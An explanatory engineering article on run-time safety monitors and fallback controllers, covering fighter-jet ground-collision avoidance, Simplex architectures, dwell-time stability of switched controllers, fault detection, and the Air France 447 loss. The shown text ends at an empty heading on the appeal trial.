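In its most recent total, from 2022, the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots in the 12 F-16s. Since an F-22 has one seat, that makes 15 aircraft and 16 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

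According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*, the Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents, but Lockheed Martin counts only one, following an analysis by a Defense Department safety office. With Lockheed Martin's count, the total falls to 13 aircraft and 14 pilots.

The undisputed case happened in Alaska in June 2020, when the software pulled a disoriented pilot's jet out of a dive. In a 2016 incident over the Gulf of Mexico, an alert sounded and the pilot recovered without the software taking control. The Safety Center called this a save because the pilot had not noticed the descent. Crediting the warning seems reasonable, but the incident isn't evidence about automatic takeover. The software took over in the third incident, in 2021, so the dispute there is presumably about whether the pilot would have recovered anyway.

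This uncertainty is partly due to the F-22's simpler trigger. The pilot sets a minimum altitude, which the software treats as a fixed floor. On the F-16 and F-35, the recovery altitude changes with the terrain below. The fixed-floor software recorded too little data for Lockheed Martin to run its usual analysis on the F-22 incidents.

Even the lowest total of saves is good evidence that the system works, given that the kind of crash it prevents accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. A count of saves can't confirm that estimate, because it leaves out the crashes that the system failed to stop.

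### Calculating the recoverable region

The car's recoverable region comes from a one-line formula, but an aircraft's depends on speed, altitude, attitude and many other variables. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between computation and caution. Engineers can calculate the region in advance, which makes it quick to check, but they usually have to use a simple shape that fits inside the true region, so the monitor sometimes switches unnecessarily. Calculating the region during operation can be more accurate, but the computer may not finish in time.

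One run-time method is to simulate the fallback. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, start with a small set of states that they already know to be safe, such as level flight well above the ground. From the aircraft's current state, software simulates the backup manoeuvre for a fixed time and calculates

safety margin = min(smallest margin to any limit on the way, margin inside the safe set at the end)

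If the result is zero or more, the aircraft can complete the manoeuvre without breaking a limit and will end up somewhere it can stay. In the braking example, the smallest margin is 10 m if the car starts braking from 60 m, and −5 m if it starts from 45 m.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, extend run-time checking to the fallback controller, so nobody has to verify it in advance either. The system always holds a sequence of commands that it has already checked. At each step the controllers propose a new sequence, and the system adopts it only if it passes the check in time. Otherwise it continues with the old one. In simulations, this method prevented collisions among F-16s controlled by neural networks that occasionally issued unsafe commands.

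### Deferring the decision

Waiting until the last safe moment is also useful when a system has several places to retreat to. Kamath, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing*, study a spacecraft whose landing site may turn out to be unsafe during descent. Working backwards from the site, they calculate every state from which the lander can reach it in one time step, then every state from which the lander can reach that set in one step, and so on. They call this series of sets a controllable tube. The lander stores the tube on board, and at each step it needs only a command that takes it into the next set.

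Kamath and colleagues treat sensor and thruster errors of a known size as a robustness problem and build an allowance for them into the sets. To handle hazards that nobody modelled, they keep several landing sites reachable for as long as possible. The lander does not have to commit to one site until it is about to lose the option of reaching another.

In an invented example, two landing pads are 200 m apart, and the lander can accelerate sideways at up to 2 m/s². To move sideways from rest and stop again, it accelerates for half the time and brakes for the other half. In *T* seconds it covers

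2 × T²/4 = T²/2 metres

If the lander comes down directly above the first pad, it needs 20 seconds to cross the 200 m to the second, so it has to choose at least 20 seconds before touchdown. If it comes down midway between the pads, each is 100 m away and it can wait until about 14 seconds before touchdown to choose. The extra six seconds give its cameras a closer look at the ground. However, the midway path uses more fuel, because the lander must move sideways even if the first pad is fine.

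The paper demonstrates the method in a simulated landing. The method checks the lander's position and speed against their limits at each time step, but does not guarantee in general that they stay within those limits between steps.

### Monitors around learned controllers

Run-time assurance is attractive for neural networks because it doesn't require anyone to understand how they work. The main aviation standard is ASTM International's F3269, revised in 2021, which covers aircraft functions that are too complex to approve by the usual methods. According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), the monitor must use trusted inputs, and engineers must hold the monitor, the switch and the fallback to a higher level of assurance than the function they protect.

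The paper warns against building the monitor into the learned component. Engineers would then have to assure both to the same level. If that level is low, the monitor offers little protection, and if it is high, they have to do the expensive work the monitor was meant to avoid. They also need evidence that no failure of the learned component can cause the monitor to fail.

The strongest recent flight results come from Singletary and colleagues, who tested a system called Guardrails on a modified F-16. Instead of switching abruptly, Guardrails blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre:

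command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit, and the pilot has full control. λ rises as the aircraft approaches the edge of its safe region, and when it reaches 1, the backup manoeuvre entirely replaces the pilot's command. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its altitude, g-force and location limits, even when the pilot tried to break them.

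All of these tests used a human pilot, so they are only indirect evidence about neural networks. Still, a pilot trying to break the limits puts heavy demands on the system, and the calculation doesn't depend on where the commands come from. Blending also avoids the disruption that an abrupt takeover can cause. However, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* says that blended systems are difficult to certify formally, which is one reason it prefers Simplex for machines with limited computing power.

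DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 fighter in flight tests. A pilot on board can return the aircraft to human control with a switch. Unlike an automatic monitor, this safeguard depends on the pilot noticing the problem in time.

A system can also avoid a crash and still fail to do its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduced random faults into the high-level commands of a simulated car. Monitoring only the vehicle's safety did not keep the car to its mission, so the paper adds a second monitor that checks whether each command is admissible for the trip. A trial with a learned driving policy led to the same conclusion, but the policy came from a different highway task and the researchers did not retrain it, so its poor results without the second monitor are weak evidence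 about learned drivers in general.

### Where the guarantee fails

A monitor's guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the machine. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee becomes invalid if the real machine behaves very differently from the model. In the braking example, this could happen if the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s².

| Monitor acts at | Dry road (5 m/s²) | Slippery road (2.5 m/s²) |
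|---|---|---|
| 45 m | Hits the obstacle at 7 m/s | Hits it at 15 m/s |
| 54 m | Stops 4 m short | Hits it at 13 m/s |
| 90 m | Stops 40 m short | Stops just in time |

The monitor that was far too cautious on a dry road is suitably cautious on a slippery one. A designer can assume the worst road and accept many false switches, or have the monitor estimate the grip during the drive. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes variants of Simplex that take the second approach or allow for network delays. Both kinds work only within bounds the designer chose beforehand.

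A monitor can also fail if it shares a sensor with the main controller. Hitomi's safe-mode trigger failed because it relied on the same faulty estimate of orientation as the normal control software. Auto GCAS depends on satellite positioning and a stored map, so it could fail if the position is wrong or a hill is missing from the map. Adding a second copy of a component may not help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies can share design faults, especially if the components are learned, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

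Running the monitor and both controllers on one computer creates a similar problem. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the monitor or the safe controller, the design no longer protects the machine. The paper proposes restarting the computer, which works only if the restart finishes before the machine leaves its recoverable region.

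The hardest case for a safety monitor is one in which no available action is safe. Auto GCAS works because a jet with enough speed can nearly always climb away from the ground, but climbing may put it in the path of another aircraft. Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed a combined system that accounts for both dangers, though it can resolve a conflict only if some path avoids both. A slow jet in a narrow valley with another aircraft overhead may have no such path. The Simplex guarantee does not cover this situation because it assumes that the system starts in a state from which the fallback can recover.

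## Two stable controllers that become unstable when alternated

A safety monitor that switches back and forth between two controllers can drive a machine further and further from its resting state, even when each controller would bring it to rest on its own. Engineers who test the normal and fallback modes separately will not find this fault, because it comes from the combination of the two controllers and the rule for switching between them.

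### State, stability and energy

The *state* of a machine is the set of numbers that, together with its controller, determines what it does next. For a pendulum, these numbers are its angle and speed. Here, a controller is *stable* if it brings the machine back to rest from any starting state, where "rest" means the condition the controller aims for, such as level flight at a set height.

Engineers often prove stability with a *Lyapunov function*, which works like energy. As a pendulum with friction swings, its angle grows and shrinks, but its total energy keeps falling until it hangs still. For other machines, the function can be any quantity that is zero at rest, positive everywhere else and always falling until the machine reaches rest.

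If a single function of this kind falls in both modes, the machine settles down however it switches. According to the lecture slides for TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, the converse is also true, so a machine that settles down under every possible switching pattern must have such a shared function. The difficult cases are therefore those where each mode has its own energy function but the two share none.

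### A worked example

The slides give a pair of controllers for a machine whose state is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both zero at rest. Written as matrices, they are

A₁ = [[−1, 10], [−100, −1]] and A₂ = [[−1, 100], [−10, −1]]

The first row of A₁ gives the rate of change of x₁, which is −x₁ + 10x₂, and the second row gives that of x₂, which is −100x₁ − x₂. The −1 terms pull the state towards rest, and the other terms make it circle clockwise. Under either controller alone, the state completes a circuit in about 0.2 time units and ends 18% closer to rest than it started.

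These circuits are long ellipses. Under A₁, a state that starts at distance 1 on the x₁ axis swings out to about 3 on the x₂ axis before it comes back in. Under A₂, they are longest along the x₁ axis.

Suppose that A₁ is active when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, so that x₁·x₂ is negative, and A₂ when x₁·x₂ is positive. Starting from (1, 0), A₁ carries the state through a quarter turn to (0, −3.01). There A₂ takes over and carries it to (−9.05, 0). Two more quarter turns take it to (0, 27.2) and then (82, 0). Each quarter turn multiplies the distance from rest by

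√10 × e^(−π/(2√1000)) ≈ 3.16 × 0.95 ≈ 3.01

The switching rule keeps each controller active while the system swings outward, then switches to the other just before the system would swing back inward. With other switching rules, the same two controllers don't cause instability.

| Switching rule | Distance from rest after one circuit, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| A₁ alone or A₂ alone | 0.82 |
| A₁ when x₁·x₂ is negative, A₂ when it is positive | 82 |
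| The same rule with A₁ and A₂ exchanged | 0.0082 |
| A₁ on one side of a straight line through rest, A₂ on the other | 0.82 |

*Studies in Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1995) discusses all of these rules, using the same pair of controllers slowed down tenfold. Exchanging the controllers makes the state shrink much faster than it does under either one alone, because each now runs only during the inward part of its swing. With the straight line, each controller completes half a turn before the other takes over, and each half turn brings the state back to the line about 9% closer to rest.

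Swapping the controllers every 0.05 time units also makes the system unstable from almost any starting point, so the instability does not depend on a rule about signs.

Checking blends of the two controllers does not reveal the danger either, because any fixed blend of A₁ and A₂, such as 30% of one and 70% of the other, is stable. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) explains that stable blends are necessary but not sufficient for stability under every switching pattern. As its title indicates, even stability under every repeating pattern does not guarantee stability under all patterns.

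### How long to wait between switches

The simplest remedy is a minimum dwell time, and energy functions show how long it has to be. For this pair, suitable functions are

V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂²

While A₁ is active, V₁ changes at the rate

20x₁(−x₁ + 10x₂) + 2x₂(−100x₁ − x₂) = −20x₁² − 2x₂² = −2V₁

The circling terms cancel, so V₁ falls at a steady proportional rate of 2. By the same calculation, V₂ falls at that rate while A₂ is active.

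A switch does not move the state, but it changes which function applies. V₂ is never more than ten times V₁, and V₁ is never more than ten times V₂, so a switch can raise the measured energy at most tenfold. If the system then stays in its new mode for a time τ, the energy falls by a factor of e^(−2τ). From one switch to the next, it therefore changes by a factor of at most

10 × e^(−2τ)

This is less than 1 when τ exceeds ln(10)/2, or about 1.15. With any longer dwell time, the energy shrinks from each switch to the next and the state returns to rest, whatever triggers the switches. A dwell time of 1.15 is long compared with the system's own motion, since the state circles its resting point almost six times in that period.

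A designer who doesn't know when the switches will come can shorten the dwell time almost not at all. Swapping the controllers every 1.142 units (23 quarter turns) can still make the distance grow by about 0.9% per switch. But a designer who knows the switching rule may not need a dwell time. With the controllers exchanged, the system in the table switches every 0.05 units and quickly approaches rest.

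Branicky proved a stability condition that takes the switching rule into account. If each mode's energy always falls while that mode is active, and is never higher when the mode takes over than it was at that mode's previous takeover, the system is stable in the weaker sense that a small disturbance stays small. TU Delft gives a stricter version, in which the energy must be lower at each takeover than at the mode's previous one, and this guarantees a return to rest. A supervisor could in principle check the condition during operation and refuse any switch that violates it.

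The thesis also analyses a common type of aircraft control system, which switches between two conventional controllers. Engineers had tested the stability of such systems only with extensive simulation, but Branicky proved stability for a realistic set of cases.

### Average dwell time

A strict minimum dwell time can hold a system in the wrong mode. In the earlier braking example, a monitor had to act 54 m from the obstacle to stop a car travelling at 20 m/s. Suppose the monitor has just returned control to the driver and must wait 1.15 seconds before it can act again. The car covers 23 m in that time, so 77 m would be needed to guarantee that it stops before the obstacle.

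In 1999 Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that the minimum need not apply to every stay. Their condition limits the number of switches N in any period of length T:

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ

Here τ is the *average dwell time*, and the *chatter bound* N₀ allows occasional bursts of quick switches. For a family of stable linear controllers like the pair above, the theorem guarantees that some finite τ is long enough for the state to decay exponentially with any chatter bound.

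The energy argument shows why. After N switches in time T, the measured energy is at most 10^N × e^(−2T) times its starting value. Replacing N with its upper limit gives

10^(N₀) × e^(−(2 − ln(10)/τ)T)

The exponent is still negative when τ is greater than 1.15, and N₀ affects only the factor in front, which can be large. With N₀ = 3 and τ = 1.5, the theorem allows the energy to rise up to a thousandfold, and the upper limit on the energy takes about 15 time units to fall back to the starting value. The state would eventually return to rest, but a real machine might have left its recoverable region long before then.

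The average condition suits a fallback mode because it allows the urgent switch to be immediate. Suppose the system may leave normal mode at any time but must then stay in the fallback for at least 2.3 time units. Entering and leaving the fallback can raise the energy at most a hundredfold, and 2.3 units of decay cancel this because ln(100)/2 is about 2.30. This gives the same protection as a wait of 1.15 in both modes without delaying the emergency response, but each false switch lasts twice as long.

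Hespanha and Morse's condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, as the pair with exchanged controllers shows. Requiring an average stay of a given length can also be less protective than requiring every stay to last that long. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a pair of controllers that is stable if every stay lasts at least 2.1 time units. When stays of about 1.1 and 4.7 alternate, the average is 2.9, but the state grows by roughly 10% per cycle because the short stay ends just as the state has swung outward.

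The energy method overestimates the dwell time needed for this second pair. With V₁ = 2x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = √2 × (x₁² + x₂²), a switch raises the energy by a factor of at most √2, and the slower mode reduces it at a rate of 0.06. The method therefore requires a dwell time of ln(√2)/0.06, or about 5.8, although a strict minimum of 2.1 is enough. Della Rossa and Tanwani note that exact methods for strict dwell times require the engineer to know how the state moves over time in each mode. The energy conditions require only the state's rate of change, which is usually much easier to obtain.

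### When waiting is dangerous

Both modes have been stable so far, but after a fault the normal mode may be unstable, and the system's error then grows for as long as it stays in that mode. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) points out that a system can spend more time in unstable modes than in stable ones and still be stable overall.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that the energy grows at a rate of 0.5 in a faulty mode and falls at a rate of 2 in the fallback, and that each switch can raise it tenfold as before. A system that spends 30 time units in the faulty mode and then 10 in the fallback is stable, because over a full cycle the logarithm of its energy changes by at most

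0.5 × 30 − 2 × 10 + ln(100) ≈ −0.4

Yet the energy grows more than three-million-fold during each stay in the faulty mode. Mathematical stability describes where the state ends up, so a stable system may still destroy the machine before it settles.

Nonlinear systems, in which the rates of change are not proportional to the state, can be worse still. Hespanha and Morse warn that a forced wait may lead to "finite escape", where the state becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, if x grows at the rate x² and starts at 1, it equals 1/(1 − t) and becomes infinite at time 1, before a dwell time of 1.15 would end.

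Designers of adaptive controllers for nonlinear systems have therefore mostly used hysteresis instead. In Hespanha and Morse's version, a supervisor chooses among several controllers, each matched to a different model of the machine. For each model, it keeps a running total of squared prediction errors, gradually discounting old errors, and adds a small constant to the total. It switches controllers only when the current model's total is at least 1 + h times the lowest total. It can then switch at any moment if the evidence is strong enough.

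When the machine itself is linear and one of the models fits it, this rule produces an average dwell time of at least

ln(1 + h)/(2λm)

where m is the number of controllers and λ sets how quickly old errors fade. With two controllers, h = 1 and λ = 0.15, the result is about 1.155, just above the requirement in the worked example. At that setting, an error loses half its weight in 2.3 time units. A smaller λ makes switching rarer but gives more weight to old evidence, so the supervisor takes longer to recognise a real change.

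Earlier analyses of hysteresis relied on showing that the switching eventually stops, which persistent noise usually prevents. Hespanha and Morse's proof holds even if the switching continues indefinitely, provided the noise and disturbances are bounded.

A system may also switch late because its detector or communications are slow. In *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, Vu and Morgansen study linear systems in which both the measurements and the controller's switches arrive late. Their stability guarantee requires an upper limit on the delays and a lower limit on the average dwell time.

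### Rapid chattering

*Chattering* is very frequent switching, usually around a single threshold. For example, a valve might raise the water level in a tank by 1 cm per second when the reading is below the target and lower it at the same speed when the reading is above. If a computer checks the level 100 times a second, the valve reverses at almost every check. This keeps the level within about a hundredth of a centimetre of the target, but a valve that can make a million movements would wear out in less than three hours.

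Hysteresis solves this but makes the control somewhat less accurate. If the valve reverses only when the level is half a centimetre above or below the target, it moves about once a second and lasts more than 11 days.

Chattering can be stable. If a fast clock alternates between A₁ and A₂, giving each equal time, the system behaves almost exactly like their average, [[−1, 55], [−55, −1]], under which the state spirals steadily in toward rest. The pair is therefore stable under very slow switching and under very fast, even switching, but it diverges when the controllers swap every quarter turn. Relying on fast switching would still be unwise, because noise near a threshold does not divide the time evenly, and each switch may cause wear or interrupt the machine's work.

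### Jolts from an out-of-date controller

Many controllers have a memory, typically a running total of past errors, which they use to correct small, persistent errors. If this total keeps growing while another controller is active, it may be badly wrong by the time the idle controller takes over.

Suppose a car is cruising at 100 km/h with its throttle at 30%, and a fallback controller on standby would hold it at 90 km/h. The fallback sets the throttle, in percentage points, to the speed error in km/h (target minus actual) plus a running total, which changes by half a point per second for each km/h of error. After a minute on standby with an error of −10, the total has reached −300. When the fallback takes over, it closes the throttle completely. Even after the car has slowed to 80 km/h, where the error is +10, the total takes about another minute to climb back to zero.

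The remedy, *bumpless transfer*, resets the idle controller's memory at the moment of switching so that its first command matches the current one. Here the total should be 40, because −10 + 40 = 30. The throttle then starts at 30% and begins to close at 5 points per second, and the car slows smoothly.

Hespanha and Morse use a design with a similar effect. All their candidate controllers share one set of memory variables, so none has an out-of-date copy. The active controller sets only how fast the command to the machine changes, so the command itself cannot jump at a switch.

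Bumpless transfer is unsuitable when the control output must change abruptly. An automatic braking system that eased from the driver's current throttle setting to braking would use up distance it needed to stop.

It also does not prevent the instability in the worked example, where the system diverges even though the two controllers have no memory and the state never jumps. Instability does not require a sudden change in the equations at each switch either. In *Instability in the simplest class of continuous switched linear systems*, Ponce, Carmona and colleagues find instability in systems with three state variables and two stable modes, even though the equations for the two modes agree at the boundary between them.

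### When good control hides a fault

The rules above assume that the system knows which mode it should be in. *Robustness of Stochastic Optimal Control for Controlled Regime-Switching Diffusions with Incorrect Models* (Pradhan and Rathia, 2025) studies machines that jump at random between regimes. It proves that a controller designed with a slightly wrong model of the regimes, or of how often they change, loses little performance, and that the loss vanishes as the model improves. But the controller in the paper can always observe the current regime, while a real one may have to infer it after a fault or a cyberattack.

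Nguyen and Zhu (2026) show in *Detection—Control Games under Hidden Modes* that the controller can make this inference harder, an effect they call *resilience-induced blindness*. Similarly, a car with a slow puncture pulls to one side, but a skilled driver corrects it so quickly that a camera tracking its lane position records hardly any change.

The model has a normal mode and a compromised one. In the simulated system, the compromised mode reduces the effect of control commands to 65% of normal and makes the sensors read 10–14% low. It also makes the machine harder to control. Without control, the fastest-growing error increases by 24% per step, compared with 4% in the normal mode.

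A detector estimates the probability that the machine is in normal mode. At each step, it updates this estimate with Bayes' rule, based on how well each of the two models predicted the latest measurement. The controller then averages the two models, weighted by these probabilities, and calculates the best commands for the averaged model. Nguyen and Zhu treat this as a game in which the detector's objective is to explain the measurements and the controller's is to keep errors and effort small. Each can perform as well as possible given what the other does, while the system as a whole performs poorly.

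The reason is that the two models make clearly different predictions only when the machine is some way from rest. Suppose, in a simplified version with one state variable, that the normal model predicts a next reading of 1.04x and the compromised model 1.24x, where x is the current error. The predictions differ by 0.2x. If the measurement noise has a variance of 0.12, each reading shifts the logarithm of the detector's odds by an average of

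(0.2x)²/(2 × 0.12)

A detector that assigns 99% probability to the normal mode needs its log-odds to shift by about 9.2 before it assigns 99% to the compromised one. If a weak controller lets x stay around 5, each reading contributes about 4.2, so three readings are enough. If a strong controller holds x near 0.5, a tenth of that value, each reading contributes a hundredth as much, about 0.042, and the detector needs about 220 readings.

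Nguyen and Zhu prove a bound for the general two-mode case. In one step, the detector's log-odds can change by at most a constant times the product of two quantities. The first is the larger of the two models' prediction errors, adjusted for noise. The second is a limit on how far apart the two predictions can be, which shrinks as the controller gets better at suppressing disturbances in both modes. The bound assumes no random noise and a fixed detector belief. Because it is only an upper limit, it shows that strong control can leave the detector with too little evidence, but not that weak control will provide enough.

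The simulations provide more direct support. Nguyen and Zhu varied how heavily the controller penalised its own effort, which made it more aggressive or more gentle, and added up the squared errors over 600 steps. Gentler controllers generally did worse when the machine stayed in one mode, as expected, but several did better than the most aggressive one when the mode changed periodically. They did so even though the score gave no credit for saving effort.

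Nguyen and Zhu repeated the comparison with many random noise sequences, testing every controller on each one. The median result still showed a reversal over part of the range, but some individual runs did not. All the evidence comes from one small artificial system, so the size of the effect in real machines is unknown.

Evidence accumulated before a fault adds to the delay. In the simplified example with x near 0.5, after 1,000 normal steps the detector's log-odds favour the normal mode by about 42. After a fault, it would need roughly another 1,000 steps to return to even odds. This in effect gives the system a long, unintended dwell time, which a cap on the log-odds would shorten.

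Nguyen and Zhu's remedy is to multiply the evidence from each reading by a factor β, which makes the detector more sensitive. In their simulations, raising β from 1 to 4, 6 or 8 substantially shortened detection delays and partly restored the advantage of aggressive control. In the simplified example, β = 4 cuts the wait from about 220 readings to 55.

A sensitive detector also overreacts to noise, because β = 4 treats each reading as four independent ones. If the detector starts from even odds and calculates a 99% probability of a fault, an ordinary Bayesian calculation from the same readings would give only 76%. The designer accepts more false switches to get fewer missed ones.

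Another option is to deliberately disturb the machine slightly so that the two models' predictions diverge. Nguyen and Zhu cite earlier work on choosing commands that preserve diagnostic information, but this reduces accuracy somewhat or requires some extra effort even when nothing is wrong. Where possible, it is better to give the detector a measurement that the controller does not suppress. For example, a tyre-pressure sensor detects a puncture however well the driver steers.

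## Airliner flight controls that withdraw their protections

On modern Airbus airliners, computers turn the pilots' commands into movements of the control surfaces. Normally, the computers block commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits. If their sensor readings differ too much, they withdraw some of this protection and give the pilots more direct control. By contrast, an F-16's ground-collision system takes control from the pilot in an emergency.

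In October 2008, false data on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, triggered a protection unnecessarily. The nose dropped suddenly, injuring at least 119 people. In June 2009, Air France flight 447, also an A330, lost a protection it needed, and all 228 people on board died.

### Normal, alternate and direct law

The most important protection is against stalling. A wing's lift increases with its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air, but only up to a certain angle. Beyond that, the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing and much of the lift disappears. To recover, the pilots have to lower the nose, even though the aircraft is already falling.

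A *control law* is the rule the computers use to translate a pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes the A330's control laws. In the table, *load factor* is the g-force that a manoeuvre produces.

| Control law | Stick forward or back | Stick left or right | Protections |
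|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sets a load factor | Sets a rate of roll | Limits on pitch, bank, load factor, speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | Sets a load factor | Sets a rate of roll | Fewer, with none for angle of attack |
| Alternate 2 | Sets a load factor | Moves the roll surfaces directly | Fewer, with none for angle of attack |
| Direct | Moves the surfaces directly | Moves the surfaces directly | None |

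In normal law, the aircraft cannot stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate and direct law replace this protection with a stall warning, which combines a voice, a cricket sound and a light.

Loss of reliable airspeed is one trigger for alternate law. The A330 measures airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three readings. If one reading differs too much from the others, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much from each other, the computers reject both and switch to alternate 2. They also switch if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, since no airliner in level flight can slow that fast.

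Suppose the two remaining readings are 270 and 97 knots. The computers can tell that at least one is wrong but not which. Pilots can use other evidence, such as engine power and the angle of the nose, to fly safely without a speed reading.

Automation that keeps acting on false readings can do harm. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. In two of them, the *autothrust*, which adjusts engine power automatically, stayed on, and engine speed fluctuated between 48% and 100%.

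Once alternate law engages, it usually stays on for the rest of the flight, as it did in 12 of the 13 cases, even though ice in a probe typically clears within a minute or two.

### The loss of Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 02:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, and the computers switched to alternate 2. The speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

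The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls. A gust was rolling the aircraft to the right, and the co-pilot responded with large side-to-side stick movements. The co-pilot also pulled the stick back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, perhaps partly because the faulty pressure readings made the altimeter show a false loss of about 300 feet.

The other co-pilot noticed they had lost their speed readings, mentioned alternate law and asked the flying pilot several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

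The climb used up speed. If the engines only balance drag, an aircraft that climbs by a height *h* slows from v₁ to v₂, where

v₂² = v₁² − 2gh

An A330 cruising at 35,000 feet moves through the air at about 460 knots. Climbing 3,000 feet would slow it by roughly 80 knots, to about 380. Flight 447 climbed about that far, and its indicated airspeed, which also falls as the air gets thinner, dropped to 185 knots.

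At 02:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The crew selected full power, and the flying pilot kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. When the captain returned at about 02:11:42, the aircraft was descending at 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

The stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, although the aircraft was still deep in a stall. The software treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. The designers had included this rule to avoid false warnings, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. But the aircraft was moving much faster than 60 knots. Its last recorded ground speed was 107 knots and its last recorded descent rate was equivalent to 108 knots, giving an overall speed of about 150 knots. The airspeed probes faced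 forwards, so they read too low when the air came steeply from below.

About half a minute later, the flying pilot correctly pushed the nose down. As the angle of attack fell, the speed readings became valid and the stall warning, which had stopped as the stall got worse, started again. A warning that stayed on, once triggered, until the sensors showed a safe angle of attack would have avoided this pattern.

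The warning restarted ten times. Two restarts coincided with nose-up movements by the flying pilot, although the BEA does not establish that the pilot was reacting to the sound. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

### What the change of control law contributed

The switch to alternate law made the stall possible by removing the protection against it. It also made the aircraft roll more readily than the pilot was used to. According to the BEA, this unfamiliar response helps explain why the aircraft kept rolling from side to side, and controlling the roll may have distracted the pilot from the climb.

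The switch did not itself raise the nose. In the BEA's simulation of the first minute, an aircraft left untouched after the autopilot disconnected rolled slowly to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. In the 13 earlier cases, crews kept their aircraft within safe limits, and altitude changed by no more than about 1,000 feet except when crews chose to descend.

Those 13 flights are only weak evidence that the fallback was safe. Even if one such failure in five led to a crash, 13 safe outcomes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The BEA also found no sign that any of the crews had followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots switch off the automatic systems and set a known pitch and engine power. Some crews from a wider set of incidents said the procedure hadn't seemed to apply, because they had no doubt that their speed readings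 were wrong.

The latch may also have mattered on flight 447. The left-hand speed became correct again after 31 seconds and the right-hand one after at most 41. The continuous stall warning began five seconds later. If two matching speeds had been enough to restore normal law, the protection might have returned just in time. But in two of the earlier cases, a crew re-engaged the autopilot while two speeds agreed but were both wrong. A designer who removes the latch therefore needs better evidence than agreement between two probes, because both can ice up at the same time.

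A less drastic fallback might have kept some protection. The angle-of-attack sensors still worked when the probes iced up, but the angle at which an A330 stalls depends on its speed relative to the speed of sound, which the computers calculate from the same probes. Without speed data, the stall warning used a fixed, higher threshold of about 10 degrees. A protective limit at that angle would have acted late, but it might still have helped, because the aircraft went on to exceed 40 degrees.

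The computers could also fall back from alternate law to an "abnormal attitudes" law, which stops them from automatically adjusting the tailplane. On flight 447, the tailplane moved 10 degrees in the nose-up direction and stayed there. The computers had rejected all the speed and angle-of-attack data, so only an extreme attitude or other inertial measurement could have triggered this law, and none did.

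### Displays, training and the crew

The display showed the consequences of the failed speed readings, including the autopilot disconnection and the change of control law, but not the failure itself. The pilots first noticed the autopilot alarm, so they had to work out the cause themselves.

The *flight director*, a pair of bars that shows pilots which way to steer, made matters worse. The bars disappeared when the speed readings failed and came back whenever two readings agreed. For ten seconds they were set for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, and later for one of 1,400, so a pilot who followed them would have held the nose up.

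The crew had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but the BEA found that pilots had little practical training in flying manually at high altitude. In cruise, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the stall warning threshold, so turbulence alone can set off the warning. It sounded in nine of the 13 earlier cases, none of which involved a loss of control. Many crews in the wider set thought the warning did not fit what else they could see. On flight 447, the first two warnings were unusually short because the iced probes temporarily raised the threshold.

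The crew contributed through the nose-up commands and poor coordination. The flying pilot never stated the intended flight path. The captain had left without explicitly naming a deputy in front of both co-pilots, and the less experienced of the two was flying. At one point the other co-pilot took control without announcing it, and the flying pilot almost immediately took it back, also without announcing it.

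### The appeal trial

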